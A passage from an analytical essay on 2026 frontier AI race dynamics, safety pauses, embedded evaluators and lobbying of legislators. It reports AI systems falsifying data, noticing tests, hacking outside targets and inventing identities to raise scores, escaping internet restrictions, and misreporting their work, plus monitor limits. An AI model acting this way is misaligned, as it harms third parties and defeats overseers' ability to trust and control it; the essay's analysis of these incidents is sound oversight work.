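| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no rival will soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
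| Every rival that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary |
| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table doesn't cover the situation that people worry about most, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause in that case too, but doesn't promise one. If it goes ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must approve the decision.

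Anthropic's second commitment works like an assurance game, since Anthropic promises restraint if its rivals show restraint. OpenAI's clause covers only the opposite case, in which OpenAI may weaken its safeguards if a rival is careless. But Anthropic's commitment applies only when it has "strong evidence" about every relevant rival, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information. Rivals that want Anthropic to match their restraint therefore have to show it what they are doing.

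Google DeepMind used to warn that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. In the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company omits that warning from the same passage and says only that its measures would protect society if "all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This omission does not commit Google DeepMind to acting alone.

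These clauses show that developers expect competition to affect their safeguards, but not that it has done so in any particular release. OpenAI's clause is also due for revision, since the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws. It gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that OpenAI also chose a tiered release for its security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. The two close rivals restricted dangerous models at about the same time, which would be unexpected if they were simply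 racing.

Anthropic probably had enough of a lead to hold back Mythos Preview for longer than most developers could without falling behind. The research group Epoch AI concluded in June that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic could also keep using the model internally, and the restriction brought it considerable attention. Amodei's estimate of the lead Anthropic lost suggests that the sacrifice was real, but he has an interest in presenting it that way.

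On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Either Anthropic had, in two months, built protections it considered adequate, or the disadvantages of waiting had become too great. The release date fits both explanations, so choosing between them would require the company's internal test results from April and June and a record of what its executives expected OpenAI to do next.

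### GPT-6 Astra and its outside testers

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, and paused some training, while it added protections. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

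Rodriguez objects that OpenAI released Astra even though testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the testers' more specific findings. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a nearly final version. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra remarked in about half of its runs that it might be under test. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned.

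Apollo reported that its own tests had settled little about Astra's safety, which is a weaker claim than saying that nobody could establish it. Part of the reason was that Apollo had three days for testing, a limit OpenAI could have changed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, using methods that included slipping malicious code into other people's software and inventing identities to deceive the developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 runs in 500. Astra often suspected that the environment was fake, and AISI could not tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour. AISI found no sabotage in a separate test in which Astra helped with AI safety research.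 On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, AISI published its own post on the attacks.

OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to misbehaviour, but said it was confident in releasing the model because Astra respected safety restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The gap was just as large when OpenAI left out the cases in which either model mentioned being tested. This is decent evidence that Astra is safer than Sol in ordinary use, but Astra is also a much better hacker, so being safer than Sol is not a demanding standard for it. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the caveats in Astra's card, adding that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish reliability elsewhere.

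Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 in similar circumstances. Apollo Research first received a version of the model on 24 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment, according to its *Scheming research*. Anthropic's system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, says that preliminary tests had found nothing egregious, but that the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it would learn little "without substantial further experiments". Both companies released their models before anyone ran such experiments.

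Outside testers may also not be free to publish everything they think. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed that its report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

The race was close when Astra came out. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, found that Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its main index at about 40% of the cost, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reported the launch as a victory over a rival. Axios reported that in August OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had spoken of urgency to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". A competitive motive is therefore plausible and would explain why OpenAI released Astra on the evidence it had, but any such explanation must also account for the weeks of delay beforehand. Competition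 may affect how long a company will wait without persuading it to skip precautions altogether.

### The race to the top

Although careless companies may lower their rivals' standards, a careful company might raise them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this upward pressure the "Race to the Top". He means showing that responsible practices are workable and then putting pressure on rivals to adopt them, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Rivals can copy published safety methods. They may also lose staff, customers or good press to a company with a better reputation, and detailed public reports on risk help outsiders judge every company.

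Most of Amodei's evidence comes from recruiting. When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that "almost without fail", once a few have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because frontier developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies in this account, and a company can become interested in a practice without changing what it releases. Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much its practices influenced them.

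Written safety policies are easier to check. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months. OpenAI published its policy in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with such policies. Anthropic also notes that some companies now use filters like its own to block bioweapons requests, and that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require published safety frameworks.

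Anthropic's example probably made other developers more willing to adopt safety policies, but governments were also pushing for them, and METR had proposed such policies before Anthropic adopted one. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised to produce them at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Google DeepMind published its framework that month.

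Anthropic reports that another part of its plan failed. It had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. More powerful models are available by the time such studies end, so the pace of releases weakens the evidence that might have justified slowing down.

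The practices that have spread most clearly are written policies and filters, which are much less burdensome than delaying a release. Giving access to embedded evaluators is harder because it exposes trade secrets. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising evaluators full employee-like access, but the companies have not provided it. Weaker practices can spread the same way. Anthropic made an exception for careless rivals before OpenAI did, and Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment gave other companies a reason not to make the same commitment.

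The main objection to the strategy is that it speeds up AI development. Amodei accepts that it works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, which is not worthwhile if the "top" is still not safe enough. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic changes the danger of each release or the number of releases. If its example made each release in the industry 20% less dangerous and its presence at the frontier led to 10% more releases a year, the total danger would fall by 12%. With 30% more releases, it would rise by 4%.

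Amodei also writes that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Anthropic could then follow slightly behind its rivals, adding less to the speed of the race while still giving them practices to copy. It would have less influence over them, but his recruiting stories all come from one of the leading companies, so they don't show how much less.

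## What developers did after publicly agreeing on the danger in 2026

Until mid-2026, a frontier developer could only guess how worried its rivals were. In September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) all publicly supported slowing down so that safety work could keep up. Each could assume that the others had read its statement, which is probably about as close as rival companies will come to common knowledge of a danger. If shared knowledge slows a race, there should be some sign of it in what they did over the following months.

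### From the Hugging Face incident to Amodei's essay

In mid-July Hugging Face detected an intruder in its data processing systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the intruder was its own AI, which had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had been taking a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that they broke into systems at Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, to get a higher score. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, also concluded that the agents were trying to raise their score and had no plan beyond that.

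The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* came out a week later, on 28 July (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to use it yet. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement within hours.

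Other developers soon reported their own incidents. On 30 July Anthropic said that a review of 141,000 test runs had shown its models hacking three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar attack in August and Google disclosed three in September.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). He also feared a repeat of the Hugging Face incident with stronger models. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

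In 2023, Amodei had seen little sense in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend.

His plan had three steps. The first, embedded evaluators, was the only step Anthropic committed to. The second was for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and the third was for their governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could keep its promise whatever its rivals did, but the steps most likely to slow the race depended on other companies and governments.

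### Agreement from rivals, refusal from governments

Altman agreed the same day that developers needed to pace the frontier, and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Musk wrote "Dario is right". *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed towards the right path. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors and called for mechanisms to put pacing into practice, but warned against letting a handful of companies control the frontier.

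They agreed more about the problem than about the remedy. Musk pointed to his earlier suggestion that competitors review each other's models before release. In July, Hassabis had proposed an industry-wide standards body that would test models. Altman favoured shared standards for monitoring and safety. These ideas could make releases safer, and tests that a model must pass could delay some releases, but none of the ideas limits how fast a company may improve its models.

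According to Alberto's essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The essay also quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, also opposed slowing down.

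Both governments later took small steps. Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord with the companies at the end of September, and Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help each government learn what the other knows about the danger, but it doesn't commit either to slowing down.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Their presence wouldn't slow development by itself, but it could make joint pacing easier to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

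Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had said much the same. But as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

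Anthropic then agreed to better terms with METR, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. Under the terms described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. The terms don't let Anthropic veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to those publicly without revealing what they cover.

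Other evaluators had weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needed the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also chose its evaluators, so any that hoped for more access had a reason to avoid offending it.

One safeguard under discussion in October would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but fewer people could then compare what two rivals were doing, and a developer needs that comparison to decide whether to hold back.

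### OpenAI's pauses and its cancelled release

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. It tightened security and expanded monitoring, which added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

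Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, reports that Altman also said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra, which had been delayed by several weeks, came out 16 days after the announcement.

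Anthropic disclosed around the start of September that it had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which was one of the incidents behind the decision. Anthropic's pause probably began before OpenAI announced its own, so the two companies seem to have paused at about the same time without either relying on the other.

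OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again after an agent in a training exercise got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September and sent questions to a public chatbot. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* says that OpenAI halted the affected run, then all other training, evaluation and tool use for those models. The pause lasted until 1 October. In August OpenAI had said that staff should stop suspicious activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, but in this case an automatic safety switch failed and staff shut the agent down two and a half hours after receiving the alert. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the incident, but outsiders would not have known about it otherwise and could have checked little for themselves.

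On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. The cancellation is stronger evidence of restraint than a training pause, because outsiders can check whether a model has been released. But Altman called it a normal product decision, on the grounds that the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI also hoped to train later models from the same base, so cancelling the release didn't waste all the work behind it.

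OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) said the company's new safety reviews were slowing its releases. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before it goes to customers. These reviews could delay more than a few models, but OpenAI decides what counts as passing.

### Anthropic's delays and how much time they gain

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. It had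 also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. The delay could matter a good deal to Anthropic's market position, but that does not show how much it slows AI.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The modeled delay is short mainly because staff can keep improving their methods on smaller models during the six weeks and then use those improvements in the postponed run, so the company recovers most of the lost time.

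Lifland is more enthusiastic about another Anthropic measure, an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work on making later models stronger. The project estimates that keeping to this throughout the takeoff in AI abilities would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. A short, recurring wait can do more than one long postponement because the company starts using each model to develop its successor two weeks late, so the successor arrives later too and the delays add up.

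Amodei wants a law that would begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The project estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, generously assuming that the wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. All these figures are medians from wide ranges and depend on the project's own model of how AI speeds up research. But even the 4-week estimate for Anthropic's voluntary measures would have to be more than ten times too low for those measures to provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

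The actions differ in what the companies gave up and in how much anyone else could verify:

| Action | Main cost | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training, longer for its largest run, and more computing for monitoring | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Several weeks of training on unreleased models | Little beyond Anthropic's own account |
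| OpenAI's September pause | Training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
| Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra | One release | That the model did not come out |
| METR's access to Anthropic | Staff time and a risk of leaks | METR's findings, apart from redactions |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks on one run | The start date, if METR can see and publish it |
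| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks' help from each new model | Compliance, if METR can see and publish it |

Neither company made its delays depend on a rival's actions, either by promising to wait as long as the other waited or by threatening to speed up if the other did. The clearest case of one company following another is OpenAI's promise of embedded evaluators, which Altman made on the day Amodei published his essay. It was also among the less demanding steps, since evaluators can monitor a company's work without slowing it down.

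These decisions are limited evidence about common knowledge because the companies made them independently. A company that stops training to fix its own security would do so whatever it thought of its rivals.

### Faster research behind the scenes

On 5 November, METR published the best outside evidence on how fast Anthropic was progressing, after an 11-week investigation that ended in late October. It estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to help from AI. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models since July, the last in September or October.

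Amodei may still have been sincere in calling for a slowdown. METR's estimate is an average over the past year, so it can't show whether Anthropic slowed after his essay, and work on the models finished in the autumn may have been well under way by then. METR also warned that the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks. But a speed-up of the size METR estimated would more than make up for the pauses. If Anthropic had made no progress for six weeks of that year and had progressed 1.9 times as fast as before for the rest, it would still have made about 1.7 years of progress at the old rate.

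METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Rivals and legislators who relied on the public report would therefore have underestimated how fast Anthropic was developing AI.

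Even METR couldn't publish its more detailed estimates, because Anthropic redacted them. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that this made METR's conclusions harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up could show others how to go faster. He has a point, but it complicates joint pacing, because the evidence that would best show rivals how fast a company is moving may also help them catch up.

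Later in November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

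Anthropic's last point matters for judging restraint by release dates, because a company can keep racing with models it never releases, much as the nuclear powers kept testing underground. The 14-day wait slightly limits this internal race, whereas an ordinary release delay doesn't affect it.

### Antitrust law, China and investors

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more and get less. An agreement among AI companies to train more slowly or release fewer models could look much like a cartel, even if its purpose was safety. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks.

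Altman replied that companies do not need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety. The two men may disagree less than his reply suggests, because Altman was talking only about shared standards for monitoring and safety. Amodei's plan also included limits on the speed of progress, which are much closer to what antitrust law prohibits.

Within a week, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Courts usually want more than similar statements and conduct to find that competitors made an agreement, so the suit may well fail. It could still make executives more careful about what they say.

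That would be a serious obstacle to the proposal to slow down together, because "we will slow down if you do" is the sort of statement a plaintiff would quote. A company is legally safer if it acts alone, gives its own reasons and makes no offer to its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly did this in 2026, though not necessarily because they feared the law.

A government rule would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made a private bargain. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to create a joint body by early 2027, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If it dealt only with safety tests and didn't limit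 the pace of development, it would run less legal risk but do less to change the incentive to race.

Competition with China limits how much even a united American industry would slow down. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months, and in his November essay he rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A gap of that size would allow a delay of far more than six weeks, so it can't fully explain why Anthropic's measures are so modest. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused a deal, he would restart research, but as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

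Investors also put pressure on developers, particularly OpenAI. On the day it announced its August pause, its shareholders were reportedly disappointed with its growth. Liu reports that its revenue had risen 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter. Both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI paused anyway, which suggests that investors don't rule out short delays after a serious security failure. They would find it much harder to accept a six-month pause with a competitor ahead.

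### Other reasons for restraint

Some people in the industry credited the employees' statement for the summer pauses. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator who signed the statement, asked whether the pauses were a "Pacing the frontier success story", though he added that next time companies should act before an incident. The timing suggests that the incident was the more likely cause. Two days after the statement, Axios reported that, according to Altman, the Hugging Face breach had already forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI's September pause also followed a specific failure of its own.

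A developer whose agents attack other companies has good reasons to stop them, whatever it believes about catastrophe. It could face lawsuits, lose customers or suffer the next attack itself. The developer bears these harms itself, unlike the hazard externality, so it doesn't need an agreement with its rivals to take them seriously. The summer and September pauses therefore show that a visible accident can stop training for a few weeks, but they are much weaker evidence that a shared fear of something worse could do the same.

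Anthropic's November delay is better evidence that belief in the danger affected what a developer did, since Amodei says no incident prompted it. But the new clusters also benefit the company by making it harder for hackers to steal its models and technology, and Anthropic plans to move more research into them to protect its algorithmic secrets. A company with no fear of catastrophe might have paid for part of this work anyway.

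Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. Amodei published his September essay about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and the investor David Sacks was among those who questioned his motives. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for a slower one. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race for the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. But Anthropic raised $81 billion on 19 November, 11 days before it announced the pretraining delay, so the announcement can't have helped sell those shares. It could still have helped the company's reputation with customers, staff and regulators.

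Liu reports that some people who commented on OpenAI's August pause suspected that companies might start to blame safety whenever a training run went badly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a pause from one made for safety reasons.

Being ahead also makes a company more willing to pause, as in the model of Roussel and colleagues. Mowshowitz thought Claude Opus 5.5 gave Anthropic enough of a lead in late September to hold back its next strong models. Anthropic's willingness to slow down while ahead is weak evidence of what it would do if it fell behind.

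Critics who accept that the concern is sincere still find the response too weak. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer pauses a good first step but wanted predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, resigned in September after warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but concludes that the industry shouldn't police itself.

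After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested a way to find out whether one company's restraint could lead to another's. He proposed that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new model at the level of Opus or Mythos until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released its next major upgrade or someone else caught up. An assurance game requires this kind of conditional restraint, and rivals could have checked it by watching for releases. Anthropic did pause general release of new frontier models in November, but Amodei tied that pause to improving the company's filters against misuse, so it would end when the filters were ready, regardless of what OpenAI did.

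## Whether briefings and warnings change policymakers

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves how long to pause in 2026. A law could make them pause for longer, but someone would first have to persuade legislators to pass it. ControlAI and similar groups think many legislators would act if someone explained the danger to them plainly. Researchers have tested parts of this idea in randomised experiments, though on easier topics than an AI catastrophe.

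### Experiments with legislators and officials

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy in late 2021. Each office received one of six messages at random. Some told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control messages only described the think tank. Each of the three types came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics.

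Schiff and Schiff then tracked which offices clicked on the links and which registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the control messages, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, so stories worked at least as well as expert information. Messages about ethics did as well as those about competition, and this held for both parties. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more than others.

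The percentages are relative, so if 10% of offices had responded to the control messages, about 13% would have responded to either of the others. Clicking a link also doesn't commit a legislator to anything, and the emails were not about catastrophe.

Briefings can also change the positions legislators take. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) reports an experiment in an unnamed US state legislature, covering 76 legislators and 16 bills to help military veterans. For each legislator, Zelizer picked four of the bills at random, and a staffer from the legislature's veterans caucus explained them in a private meeting. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills explained to them and 8.1% of the others, a relative increase of more than 60%.

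The meetings seem to have informed legislators as well as reminding them that the bills existed. Legislators who had heard about a serious drafting error in one bill were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for that bill, even though the sponsor had corrected the error by then. Zelizer warns that this evidence comes from a single bill, which he picked out afterwards.

Most of the effect came from legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. Those with little in common with the sponsor hardly responded. A campaign that works the same way would quickly win over people already inclined to support it, then gain support more slowly.

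Bills for veterans are also unusually easy to support. Six of the 16 reached a vote, and only one of those six received any votes against. The other ten usually failed because of money. One, which would have let student officers keep their scholarships for longer, probably failed because it would have cost the state about $200,000 a year. If legislators let a popular bill fail over that amount, a briefing alone is unlikely to persuade them to pass a rule that could cost AI companies billions.

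Officials can also change their minds when the evidence goes against their party. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, gave state and local policymakers across the United States established expert findings on three policy debates. The policymakers' beliefs and preferences both moved towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their party. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, got nearly identical results using Lee's published code, which makes a calculation error unlikely but doesn't test the finding on other officials.

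The quality of the evidence also affects whether policymakers change their views. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment with 232 elected local officials in the United States. Evidence from several large studies raised their support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while anecdotes and single small studies barely changed it. Nobody can run large studies of an AI catastrophe that has not happened, so people who warn of one have to rely on expert judgement, laboratory tests and incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. Officials may treat all of these as weak evidence.

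### How ControlAI briefed parliamentarians

ControlAI started briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024, with no contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI's García Martínez (2025) says she wrote to lawmakers without an introduction, kept following up until they answered, and offered a 45-minute meeting. Between 80% and 85% of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI.

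When García Martínez said that AI could cause human extinction, she had to prove it, and as a campaigner she lacked the authority. So she began with the 2023 statement in which leading scientists and the heads of AI companies called reducing that risk a global priority, and let the parliamentarian read the signatories' names. Some parliamentarians objected that executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. She replied that scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio give the same warning, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

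One parliamentarian told her that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. The parliamentarian may have accepted every claim about the technology and still seen no need for a law. A briefing on the danger would not correct that trust in boards unless it also covered the pressure on companies to race.

At the end of a meeting, García Martínez asked for support for a public statement. It cites the experts' warning, adds that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Parliamentary staff had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed the statement.

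The statement falls short of the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants. The promise it refers to comes from the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto, according to the House of Lords Library, so Labour MPs who signed were asking the government to keep their own party's promise. By the end of 2025 ministers had still not published a bill.

### From one in three to nearly half

By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. These figures come from an evaluation by the pseudonymous lgonza and a co-author, who report that about 48.5% of lawmakers who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting, excluding those who signed without one.

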